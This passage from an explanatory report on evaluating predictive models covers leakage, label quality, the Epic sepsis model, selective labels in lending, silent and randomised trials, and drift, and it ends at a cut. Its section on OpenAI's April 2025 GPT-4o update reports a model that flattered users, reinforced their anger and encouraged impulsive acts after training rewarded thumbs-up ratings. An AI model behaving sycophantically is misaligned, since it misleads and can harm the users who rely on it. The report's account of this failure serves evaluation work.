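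| Search for leakage | the time each input entered the database; who is in the training and test data | a list of inputs to remove, and a new result | information from after the decision |
| Test on later periods, other sites and subgroups | cases unlike the training data | a separate result for each | a shortcut, or a pattern that has expired |
| Compare with a simple model and current practice | the same test cases | the difference in results | a pattern that only repeats what staff already know |
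| Change the inputs | altered or invented cases | changes in the score | an input that matters when it shouldn't, or works in the wrong direction |

The order matters because an early fault can invalidate the later steps. If the label is wrong, good results at ten other hospitals show only that the model reliably predicts the wrong thing.

### Pass marks before results

The Federal Reserve advises banks to begin developing a model with a clear statement of its purpose. A hospital might write that its sepsis model will score every adult on the general wards, and that a nurse will go to the bedside of any patient with a high score before anyone has ordered treatment. The test would therefore exclude patients in intensive care and any scores from after the first antibiotic order. The hospital can then set pass marks, for example that the model must catch 60% of sepsis cases before treatment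 starts, with at most seven false alarms for each correct one.

Testers who see the results first can choose whichever measure makes the model look best, often without meaning to. For *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a sepsis model from Epic, a large American supplier of hospital software, on 198,494 hospital visits in a silent trial, with the scores hidden from staff. They compared the scores with three official definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition American hospitals use for quality reporting, 0.89 under the one common in research and 0.85 under the one for public health statistics. On a measure of how many alerts are correct, however, the model did best under the research definition. A vendor could truthfully advertise any of these figures, so a hospital should decide which definition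 matters to it before it sees the results.

### How many cases the test needs

Suppose a hospital expects a sensitivity of 0.80 and wants to estimate it to within 5 percentage points. With *n* positive cases, the standard error of the estimate is √(0.8 × 0.2 / *n*), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. Setting that distance to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

*n* = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246.

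Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that the model flags, so only patients who have sepsis count towards the 246. If 2% of records are sepsis cases, the hospital needs about 246 / 0.02 = 12,300 records. Halving the margin of error to 2.5 percentage points would quadruple this to about 49,200.

An observed sensitivity of 0.80 would not clearly meet a pass mark of 0.80, since the true figure could be 0.75. It is safer to require the lower end of the interval to meet the pass mark, which with 246 cases would take an observed sensitivity of about 0.85. The formula also assumes that cases are independent, so ten visits by one patient provide less information than single visits by ten patients.

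Performance is harder to estimate for small groups. A group that makes up a tenth of the 12,300 records and has the same rate of sepsis contributes about 25 positive cases, which widens the margin for that group to roughly 16 points. Even the very large study by Dutta and colleagues had only 36 sepsis cases under the research definition among patients recorded as multiracial or of another race. A hospital with too few cases can combine data with other hospitals, or report that it doesn't know how well the model works for that group.

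### What the label measures

To check a label, the tester can draw perhaps 200 records at random and ask two specialists to judge each one from the full file, separately and without seeing the model's score. If the label often differs from both specialists' judgments, it is probably a poor proxy, as cost is for illness. Comparing the model with either specialist cannot settle how accurate it is if the two often disagree with each other.

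*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) describes how the radiology department of a major American hospital considered five image-reading tools over 11 months in 2019. The researchers observed 31 meetings and held 22 interviews. All five tools came with impressive performance figures. One that estimates a child's bone age from an X-ray of the hand had a reported AUC of 0.989 for telling normal from abnormal development. The department's managers, who were radiologists themselves, were disappointed with all five tools after they ran each one on the hospital's own images and compared the outputs mainly with senior colleagues' judgements.

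Looking for an explanation, the managers began to question the "ground truth", the labels that developers treat as correct answers. The labels for the bone-age tool were averages of three specialists' estimates, but radiologists use different reference atlases and sometimes disagree with their own earlier readings. In the developers' evaluation of the mammogram tool, radiologists had seen only the current image. In ordinary work they would also check the patient's earlier images, and failing to do so counts as malpractice. The managers realised their own pilot labels had similar weaknesses.

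The department still went ahead with three tools. Existing methods for judging bone age and measuring brain tumours were so inconsistent that even a flawed tool might help, and the third tool only moved urgent chest X-rays up the queue. The future of the two breast-cancer tools remained unclear. Biopsies and long-term follow-up would have given better labels for them, but such labels are slow and expensive to collect.

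This evidence comes from one department, whose pilots relied largely on expert opinion, so nobody can say how much of the disappointment was due to the tools. That uncertainty is a good reason to examine the labels before a pilot. In *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023) advise managers to look beyond performance reports and find out what ground truth the developers used.

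### Searching for leakage

To search for leakage, the tester lists when each input's value entered the database and removes any value that arrived after the moment of prediction. In a loan file, the number of calls from the collections department is easy to spot, since collectors call people who have already missed a payment. Overwritten fields are harder to spot. If the bank replaces a customer's old address after a move, a loan file from 2021 may contain an address from 2023. The tester can also train a small model on each input alone and investigate any input that predicts the outcome suspiciously well.

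Information can also leak from the test cases into the training data. If one of a customer's two loans is in the training data and the other is in the test data, the model may do well by recognising the customer, so all of a person's records should go in the same set. Filling in missing incomes with the average of the whole dataset also leaks information, because that average includes the test cases. The model passes if its performance still meets the original pass marks after these leaks are fixed.

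Researchers often make such mistakes. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 reviews that had found errors in published research. Every review reported leakage, and together they covered 294 affected papers in 17 fields. In one study, a model that predicted high blood pressure used the patient's blood-pressure drugs as an input. In another, images of the same patients appeared in both the training and the test data. Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage more broadly than most, because they also count unrepresentative test data. A running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields when it was last updated in May 2024.

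These totals do not give the share of all papers with leakage, because the two researchers looked for reviews that had found problems. They regard the count as a lower bound, since most reviewers read the papers but not the code. In their own check of civil war research, every paper claiming that complex models predicted the outbreak of war far better than logistic regression contained leakage. Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers alone, and once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected them, the complex models were not substantively better.

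They therefore propose a 21-question form in which the developer has to argue that each type of leakage is absent. A deployer could ask a vendor to complete one, but the answers would still need checking against the data and code, which many vendors keep secret.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic's sepsis model is the best-known failure of a model in live use, and it involves both the label and the timing of inputs. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model was a form of logistic regression, which is normally fairly easy to read, so it was opaque more because of commercial secrecy than complexity.

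In 2021, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model, using 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%, under a definition that drew on federal surveillance criteria and on diagnosis codes combined with clinical signs. The researchers compared these cases with the scores the model had produced every 15 minutes. They found an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of all stays, and about one in eight of those involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%.

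According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh traced the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise as sepsis and when they would recognise them. Singh thought this definition was not the one that matters to patients, but did not think Epic's analysis was wrong.

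If so, some of the model's apparent skill may have come from the clinicians. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 77,582 stays at the same medical centre, 3,766 of them with sepsis. It scored the model three times, each time discarding more of the later predictions.

| Predictions included | AUC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that were correct |
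|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate blood test counted as signs that clinicians suspected sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the formal criteria. Before those orders, the model did no better than guessing.

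Earlier predictions are also based on less data, which could explain part of the fall. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but not clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the AUC of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The larger drop suggests that Epic's model depended on clinicians' behaviour, and its inputs did include antibiotics. But the difference between the two drops is modest, so the lack of early data probably mattered too.

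Epic has disputed the criticism. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that other organisations had used the same model in different workflows and reported benefits for patients. Patients may have benefited, since an alert may prompt action even when a doctor already suspects sepsis, but a test on past data cannot show whether they did.

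Epic released a second version in 2022, built from many decision trees and tuned to each hospital's records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tracked its predictions over 227,091 visits at four American health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and from 0.80 to 0.90 counting only predictions made before clinicians showed any suspicion of sepsis. The new version did better than the old one at every site. This is strong evidence that Epic largely fixed the model's dependence on clinicians' orders, although the new version is harder to interpret.

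Even with the new version, only 13% to 26% of alerts were correct when the threshold was set to catch 60% of cases. Patients were counted as having sepsis only if they had cultures and antibiotics, so the study missed those whose sepsis was never treated. Staff were also already receiving the alerts, which may have influenced who got those tests and drugs, though sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch. Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

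### Later periods, other sites and subgroups

A bank can check whether a model's patterns hold over time by training it on loans from 2018 to 2022 and testing it on loans from 2023. A random split would mix the years and hide any pattern that had stopped working. Epic trained its first sepsis model on records from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, so some of its patterns may have been out of date by the time hospitals used it.

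A test at another site can expose shortcuts, like the hospital cues in chest X-rays, as well as real differences between patients. Researchers compared the first Epic model across nine hospitals and found that it did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common (Michigan Medicine, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). Sepsis is probably harder to distinguish from other conditions in sicker patients.

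Even a model that ranks patients well at every site may need a different threshold at each one. Wong and colleagues found that the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases with the second Epic model was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many patients whom the lower one caught. Each site should therefore have to meet the pass mark separately, since a good average can hide a hospital where the model fails.

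Subgroups can be medical or administrative as well as demographic. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, the second Epic model had an AUC of 0.89 overall under the research definition but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. The overall figure included 135,163 visits by people who went home from the emergency department, almost none of whom had sepsis. Ranking these patients as low risk is easy, and it raises the AUC without helping a doctor decide which admitted patients need attention. The tester should therefore report results for the people staff will be unsure about.

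### A simple model and current practice

The tester also needs a simple model as a baseline. A bank can fit a logistic regression with five or ten inputs to the same training data and run it on the same test loans. If the complex model's advantage is too small to matter to the business, the bank gains little by using a model whose drivers it can't identify. The repaired civil-war models would fail this test, and the first Epic model barely beat the simple alternative that Kamran and colleagues built.

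Comparing a model with current practice shows what it could add, since staff already catch many cases without help. In the 2021 Michigan test, the model flagged 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, but clinicians had already given timely antibiotics in 660 of those. The remaining 183, or 7% of all sepsis cases, are a better guide to the model's possible benefit. A bank can compare a new loan model's score with its existing one by counting the defaults under each at the same approval rate. A fair pass mark is a reduction in defaults, or in missed patients, that is larger than chance would explain and enough to repay the cost of the system.

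### Changing the inputs

The tests described so far use past cases unchanged. A tester who can submit altered cases to the model can also examine directly what drives its recommendations, without access to its code. Each deployer would have to adapt the example thresholds below.

| Test | Example | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an input | retrain a sepsis model without treatment orders | the model still meets the original pass marks |
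| Change an input that should not matter (invariance) | put a different name on the same loan application | no decision changes, and no score moves by more than 0.01 |
| Change an input that should matter in a known direction | raise an applicant's debts and leave income alone | the risk of default never falls |
| Submit cases written by experts | a pneumonia patient with and without asthma | every safety-critical case is right, and at least 90% of the others |

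Removing an input is most informative when the developer retrains the model without it. A hospital that has bought a finished model usually can't do that, but it may be able to leave the field blank or shuffle its values among patients. Either method can create records that no real patient could have, and the model may give odd results on them. A model without antibiotic orders may use blood-culture orders instead, so the tester should remove related inputs as a group. A small loss of accuracy shows that the model can predict nearly as well without an input, but the original version may still have used it.

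Invariance tests are suited to cues that should not affect a recommendation, such as a marker in the corner of an X-ray or the format of a CV. They need many pairs of cases, because a fault may affect only a few. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* random pairs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so 300 pairs without a failure make it unlikely that the rate is above 1%. A model that passes a test on names may still discriminate, because a postcode or a school can carry much of the same information.

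For a directional test, the tester has to change every input that depends on the altered one. Raising an applicant's debts, for example, should also raise the ratio of debt to income, or the figures will be inconsistent. The tester needs to investigate any failure, because either the model or the expectation may be wrong. The pneumonia model with the asthma rule would have failed this test, since adding asthma lowered the predicted risk.

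Experts can add unusual or difficult cases to the test that past data barely cover, such as an applicant with large savings and no credit history. At least two experts should each write down the answer they expect before seeing the model's, and the tester should drop any case on which they disagree. Because the experts chose these cases, the share the model gets right is not an estimate of its accuracy in ordinary use.

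All four tests, like reading a model, depend on somebody suspecting the right problem. Buyers also need permission to submit altered cases, and they should ask for it in the contract.

### Applicants whose repayment nobody saw

Because of selective labels, a lender can lack repayment outcomes for most of its past applicants, because it refused them. *Hidden Tails* (2026) reports that LendingClub, an American online lender, received 390,644 applications in the 2012 data, made 53,367 loans and refused the other 337,277 applications. Repayment is therefore visible for only 14% of applicants. None of the 180,903 applicants with a credit score below 660 received a loan.

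A new model could predict repayment well on those 53,367 loans and still do badly on everyone else. The approved applicants may also be unusual in ways that the data do not record. Suppose loan officers normally refused people with short job histories but made exceptions for those who brought a letter from a new employer. If the letters were never recorded, the data would show only that applicants with short job histories repaid. A model trained on those data may approve an applicant with a short job history and no letter. Testing it on other approved loans would not expose the mistake, because the borrowers with short job histories in that group had letters too.

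Retraining can make the problem worse. If the model approves only people with steady jobs, the next round of data will contain only those people and can't be used to correct the model's errors about anyone else. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that a lender who keeps learning only from accepted cases can end up with a model arbitrarily far from the one it would settle on if it saw every outcome.

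Lenders have long used a partial remedy called "reject inference", which estimates how refused applicants would have behaved from the behaviour of similar people who got loans. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) reports that Crook and Banasik tested the assumption this requires in 2004 and found that it held only under narrow conditions. A related method, also a partial remedy, gives extra weight to approved applicants who resemble the refused ones. It requires that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval, which *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes as rarely reasonable. LendingClub's applicants below 660 had no such chance. Both methods also fail if officers acted on information like the employer's letter.

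If applications reach loan officers at random, a tester can use a lenient officer's loans to compare the model with a stricter officer. Suppose the lenient officer approves 90% of her applicants and the strict one approves 60%. The tester can have the model refuse the riskiest of the lenient officer's approved loans until 60% of her applicants remain, then compare defaults on those loans with defaults on the strict officer's. This method uses only observed outcomes, but it can't test the model on people whom even the lenient officer turned away. For patients whose recovery nobody could observe, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) proposes asking experts what would probably have happened, and reporting results based on their answers separately from those based on known outcomes. The experts' answers are open to the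 same doubts as the radiologists' labels.

A lender can also report a range instead of a single figure. Suppose a new model would approve 500 past applicants. The lender approved 450 of them, of whom 36 defaulted, and refused the other 50. If all 50 would have repaid, the default rate is 36/500, or 7.2%. If none would have, it is 86/500, or 17.2%. If the maximum allowed default rate is 10%, the lender cannot tell from the data alone whether the model passes. If the lender assumes that the refused applicants would have defaulted at no more than three times the 8% rate of the others, the upper limit falls to 9.6% and the model passes. The ranges let everyone see how much the conclusion depends on the assumption. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops ranges of this kind for cases in which decision-makers had information that is not in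 the data.

A lender can observe the missing outcomes only by approving a random selection of the applicants it would normally refuse. If it made 500 such loans of $2,000 each, and 30% of the borrowers defaulted with nothing recovered, it would lose $300,000 of principal and learn the default rate to within about 4 percentage points. Lending to 150 people who could not repay can also harm them, so the loans need to be small and within the rules on affordability. A hospital cannot do the same when the missing outcome is what would happen to a sick patient without treatment.

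## Trials and monitoring in live use

Tests on past data assess predictions that nobody acted on. Once staff can see a recommendation, they may ignore it, follow it too readily, or learn nothing new from it. A trial should therefore test staff decisions by comparing how people fare when staff have the recommendation with how they fare when similar staff do not.

### From a correct alert to a better outcome

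Suppose 100 hospital patients will develop sepsis and a model flags 80 of them. Doctors already suspect sepsis in 60 of the 80. The alerts lead them to treat 10 of the other 20 earlier, which prevents serious harm in 2. The model's sensitivity is 80%, but its alerts have helped two patients, and the hospital has to weigh that benefit against the time nurses spend on false alarms.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk scores in criminal courts and found that the scores had so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. In one earlier review they cite, scores used before trial had AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73, clearly better than guessing. But a score can predict well and still be no more accurate than a judge, and even a score that predicts better than judges won't improve their decisions if they disregard it. *AI as an intervention*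 similarly argues that hospitals should judge a model by what happens to patients.

Asking staff whether a tool helps is a poor substitute for measuring its effect. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) cites a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, so the 19% figure is a poor guide to the effect of today's tools, but people can probably misjudge newer tools just as badly.

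### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the model runs on live cases while its outputs stay hidden from the people making the decisions. A hospital, for example, connects the model to its records and has it score each patient at the point when staff would see the score if the model were in use. The hospital stores the inputs as they arrived, the score, the time and the model version, and later adds what staff did and what happened to the patient. It can then compare the results with the pass marks from the earlier test, and count missing inputs, late scores and alerts per shift, which old records often can't show.

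Before the trial starts, the hospital also needs to decide what would end it early, such as a fault that records missing blood test results as zeros. It needs to decide, too, whether anyone may look at a hidden score if a patient could be in danger.

*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London. A model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions to the hospital's heart services in the first half of 2024. The researchers calculated the results month by month, which can show a decline that a single overall figure would hide.

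*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model tested at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images to predict which young children with a swollen kidney would need surgery for a blockage. On held-out images, it had an AUC of 0.90. Between August and December 2020, the researchers ran it silently on 523 new kidney scans from 150 patients. Its AUC on these scans was 0.50, no better than guessing, and at the chosen threshold it flagged every kidney as blocked.

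The new patients were younger, and the mix of left and right kidneys had changed, but giving the model both facts raised the AUC only to 0.51. The file format caused most of the problem. The original images were compressed JPEG files, and the new ones were PNG files. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85, and a retrained version reached 0.91 in a second silent trial. As with the chest X-rays, more images from the original source would not have exposed the problem.

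Hospitals have no formal guidelines for silent trials, according to *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*. The University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reports that an international project is drafting some, and that the project's leader would like silent trials to become mandatory. Silent trials would still not show how staff respond to a model's scores, which is the main question, because staff don't see the scores during the trial.

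### Small releases

After the silent trial, a deployer can let a few people act on the output, for example on one ward or for 1% of customers. It keeps recording the same data as in the silent trial, and adds what staff did with each recommendation, how long they took and, if they departed from it, why. Before this stage starts, it should set limits that would end it, such as any death that reviewers link to a wrong score, or more than 12 alerts per nurse per shift, and name someone with the authority to switch the model off.

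A small release can catch frequent problems but not rare ones. If 500 patients pass through without a serious error, the true rate could still be about 3/500, or 0.6%, which would mean about 600 errors among 100,000 patients. Expanding in steps, say from 500 patients to 5,000, is safer than going straight from one ward to every hospital. Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. A team that tests the accumulating results for harm five times, each at the usual 5% level, has about a 14% chance of stopping a harmless model, so statisticians set stricter limits for early tests.

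Even a smooth release doesn't show what effect the model had. If deaths on the ward fall after a launch in March, the end of the flu season may explain the drop.

### Randomising cases, staff or sites

A randomised comparison accounts for the effect of a flu season, because both groups go through it at the same time. Organisations can randomise which cases, staff or sites get the recommendation.

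| Chance assigns | Example | Advantage | What can distort the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | a judge sees the score only in even-numbered cases | needs the fewest cases | the judge carries habits from one case to the next |
| Staff | half the loan officers see the score | each officer works in one consistent way | officers talk to one another, and some are better than others |
| Sites | half the hospitals switch on the alert | little spillover between groups | a few unusual hospitals can sway the result |

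Suppose a hospital group hopes that alerts will cut deaths among sepsis patients from 10% to 8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, it needs this many patients in each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.02² ≈ 3,200.

Assigning whole hospitals to each group requires far more patients than assigning patients individually, because patients at the same hospital resemble one another. With *m* patients per hospital and a correlation *ρ* between them, the number of patients needed grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. For 500 patients per hospital and a correlation of 0.01, the factor is about 6, so the trial needs about 38,000 patients at 77 hospitals. In a trial of this size, an independent committee normally reviews interim results and can stop the trial if one group is clearly doing worse.

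### A risk score for judges in Wisconsin

After an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether the person can go free on a signature bond, a promise to return to court, or must first deposit cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses nine facts about age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. The assessment is a simple points system that anyone can read, so the county's trial of it is useful mainly as an example of how to test a recommendation.

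*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in which court staff numbered cases in order of arrival. Judges received a printout with the scores and the recommendation for even-numbered cases and no printout for odd-numbered ones. The interim data cover 1,891 people from the first year. Judges gave signature bonds to 705 of the 943 people whose cases had no printout and to 705 of the 948 whose cases had one.

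The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the printout and 75.5% with it, according to *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025). Judges became more willing to impose bail where the formula recommended it and more willing to release people where it didn't, and the two changes roughly cancelled out in these totals.

To test whether the decisions became more accurate, the researchers had to work around selective labels, since nobody sees how people given bail would have behaved without it. Because the two groups were formed at random, about the same share of people in each must be able to stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Each of these people either gets a signature bond, and appears in the data as a success, or gets unnecessary bail. If the share of visible successes is one percentage point higher in one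 group, the share given unnecessary bail must be about one point lower.

In the interim counts, the share of cases in which someone got a signature bond and committed no new crime was 52.4% without the printout and 53.1% with it, which implies 0.7 points less unnecessary bail. The share in which someone got a signature bond and did commit a new crime fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Total errors fell by 1.7 points, a difference that chance could easily produce in a sample this small. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data and more refined estimates and also found no significant improvement. They estimated that always following the formula would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judges imposed.

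*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reported the final results for cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The scores again changed judges' decisions. Among people rated 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the judge had the score and 58% when the judge did not. But the two groups did not differ significantly in the share of people who committed a new crime (28% with scores, 27% without), or in missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities.

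The researchers' best guess is that the score was weak at telling people apart and that bail hardly changed behaviour. They estimated that only about 5% of arrested people would behave differently depending on the bail decision. If so, even perfect predictions could have prevented few crimes or missed hearings through bail, although they could still have spared people from paying bail unnecessarily.

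In *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that the county's judges would get the score for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020, four years before the final report on these results.

### A breast-screening trial in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women attending breast screening to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every X-ray. In the other, a model scored each woman's X-rays from 1 to 10, and two radiologists read those with the highest score while one read the rest. Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that radiologists working with the model found 338 cancers among 53,043 women, against 262 among 52,872 in the standard group. Radiologists working with the model also did 44% fewer readings and had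 about the same rate of false positives.

Screening finds some cancers that would never have caused harm, so finding more is not necessarily a benefit. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which are found between screenings. In *The Lancet* in 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported 82 of these in the group with the model and 93 in the standard group. Allowing for chance, the true rate with the model could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial did not establish that the model reduces interval cancers, but it ruled out a large increase and showed a clear saving in radiologists' time.

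Reaching these conclusions did not require knowing which features of an X-ray produced a score of 10. This is the kind of evidence London had in mind when he compared models with aspirin. The evidence applies to this model, used in this way, in a screening programme like Sweden's.

### How effects change as staff get used to a tool

In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 accounted for how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. Their July 2026 paper also divides a tool's effect into parts.

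| A doctor who... | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| has never had the tool | 70% |
| uses it today for the first time | 78% |
| has used it on every case for six months | 73% |
| used it for six months and loses it today | 66% |

The immediate effect is the gain on first use, here 8 points. The habituation effect is the change that comes from repeated use, here a loss of 5 points. The overall effect after six months is therefore a gain of 3 points. Reporting only the overall effect would hide a problem that training might fix, such as doctors ignoring the alerts or accepting them without thought. The skilling effect is the difference between doctors who have lost the tool and doctors who never had it, here a loss of 4 points.

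Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of such a loss at four Polish centres. Doctors working without AI detected growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced an AI tool and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

Assigning the tool case by case makes these effects hard to see. A doctor who has it for half of her patients gets only half as much exposure as she would after a full launch, and she carries her new habits over to the other half. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, staff agree with the tool more and more as they use it. In a long trial, the estimated benefit then differs from the true one by

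−(1 − *p*)(2*μ* − 1)*β*,

where *p* is the share of cases with the tool, *μ* is the tool's accuracy and *β* is the rise in agreement after full exposure. If *p* is 0.5, *μ* is 0.9 and *β* is 0.2, the trial understates the benefit by 8 percentage points. If staff grow tired of wrong alerts instead, it overstates the benefit.

The Wisconsin trial assigned the score case by case. Imai and colleagues looked for carry-over between cases and found none, but acknowledged that their test might have been too weak to detect it.

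Wang and Baiocchi propose dividing staff into four groups: one always has the tool, one never has it, one gains it on staggered dates, and one loses it on staggered dates. This separates the effects but requires many staff. In their simulations of growing agreement, the design estimated the overall effect better than case-by-case assignment only with more than about 175 staff when habits carried over strongly, and more than about 3,700 when they carried over weakly. The design also doesn't solve spillover between colleagues. For example, if alerts send more patients to intensive care, those patients can take beds from patients whose doctors have no alerts, so the trial may have to assign whole hospitals rather than individual staff.

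### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Online companies routinely run randomised comparisons, called A/B tests, in which chance decides which users get the current version of a product and which get a new one. OpenAI ran such a test before it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's own account of what went wrong.

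OpenAI's update combined several changes. One was a new reward signal (a score used in training to make some kinds of answer more likely) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, so it had no measurements to support the testers' concern and based its decision on the users' reaction.

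OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT‑4o on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the updated model flattered users. It also reinforced their doubts and anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

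The random assignment probably worked as intended, so if users in the test preferred the new version, the update caused the preference. But the test could not show why they preferred it. People may give a thumbs-up because an answer is correct or because it agrees with them, and either way the approval figure rises. Approval was a proxy for usefulness, much as cost was a proxy for illness in the American health model. Since the training had also rewarded thumbs-up, the test partly measured whether the training had increased them. Reading a random sample of the approved answers might have revealed the reason.

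Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early, tentative assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI published no figures from the A/B test, so outsiders cannot tell how strong the favourable evidence was.

The company then said it would treat problems with behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned an extra trial phase for volunteers in some cases, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. If the first rule had applied in April, the testers' doubts could have stopped the release.

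### Drift and feedback after release

A model that passes its trials can still get worse as the people it scores or the world around them change. This is called drift, and it takes two main forms.

In the first, the inputs change. If 20% of a bank's loan applicants were under 30 at launch and 35% are now, the model is working on a different population. Banks often measure this with the population stability index, which adds up (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*) over all groups, where *e* is a group's share at launch and *a* is its share now. In this example, the index is 0.115. By a common rule of thumb, values above 0.1 are worth a closer look and values above 0.25 suggest a major change. The bank can calculate the index every day because it doesn't depend on loan outcomes. But a large shift may be harmless, and a small shift in an important input, such as the file format in Toronto, can ruin the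 model's predictions.

In the second form, the link between inputs and outcome changes. For example, applicants may look the same as before, but those with short job histories now default more often because employers have started cutting recent hires. The bank can detect this only by tracking outcomes. If the model gave 1,000 borrowers a 5% risk each, the bank should expect about 50 defaults, with a standard deviation of about 7. Seventy-five defaults would be far too many to attribute to chance. If default is defined as, for example, "missed three payments in a row within two years", the bank must wait two years for the full count, so it also needs an early sign such as a missed first payment.

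Feedback is harder to detect, because acting on a prediction changes the data used to judge it. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients, of whom 60 would deteriorate without extra care. Nurses respond quickly and prevent half of those cases, so the records show 30 patients who deteriorated and 70 apparent false alarms. The model's measured precision falls from 60% in the silent trial to 30% because its alerts work. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the new version will underestimate the risk to such patients, as the pneumonia models did for patients with asthma. The hospital should therefore at least record which patients had an alert and how staff responded. Where it is safe, a deployer can also withhold the recommendation in a small random share of cases, to provide a comparison that the model's recommendations haven't affected.

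*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews from May 2026, found that many authors recommend monitoring but few specify which measures to use, what level should trigger action or who is responsible. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, from July 2026, found little direct evidence of how organisations actually monitor, adapt or retire models. Once the European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems apply, providers will have to collect data on how their systems perform in use, and deployers will have to monitor how the systems operate.

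### Zillow's home-buying losses

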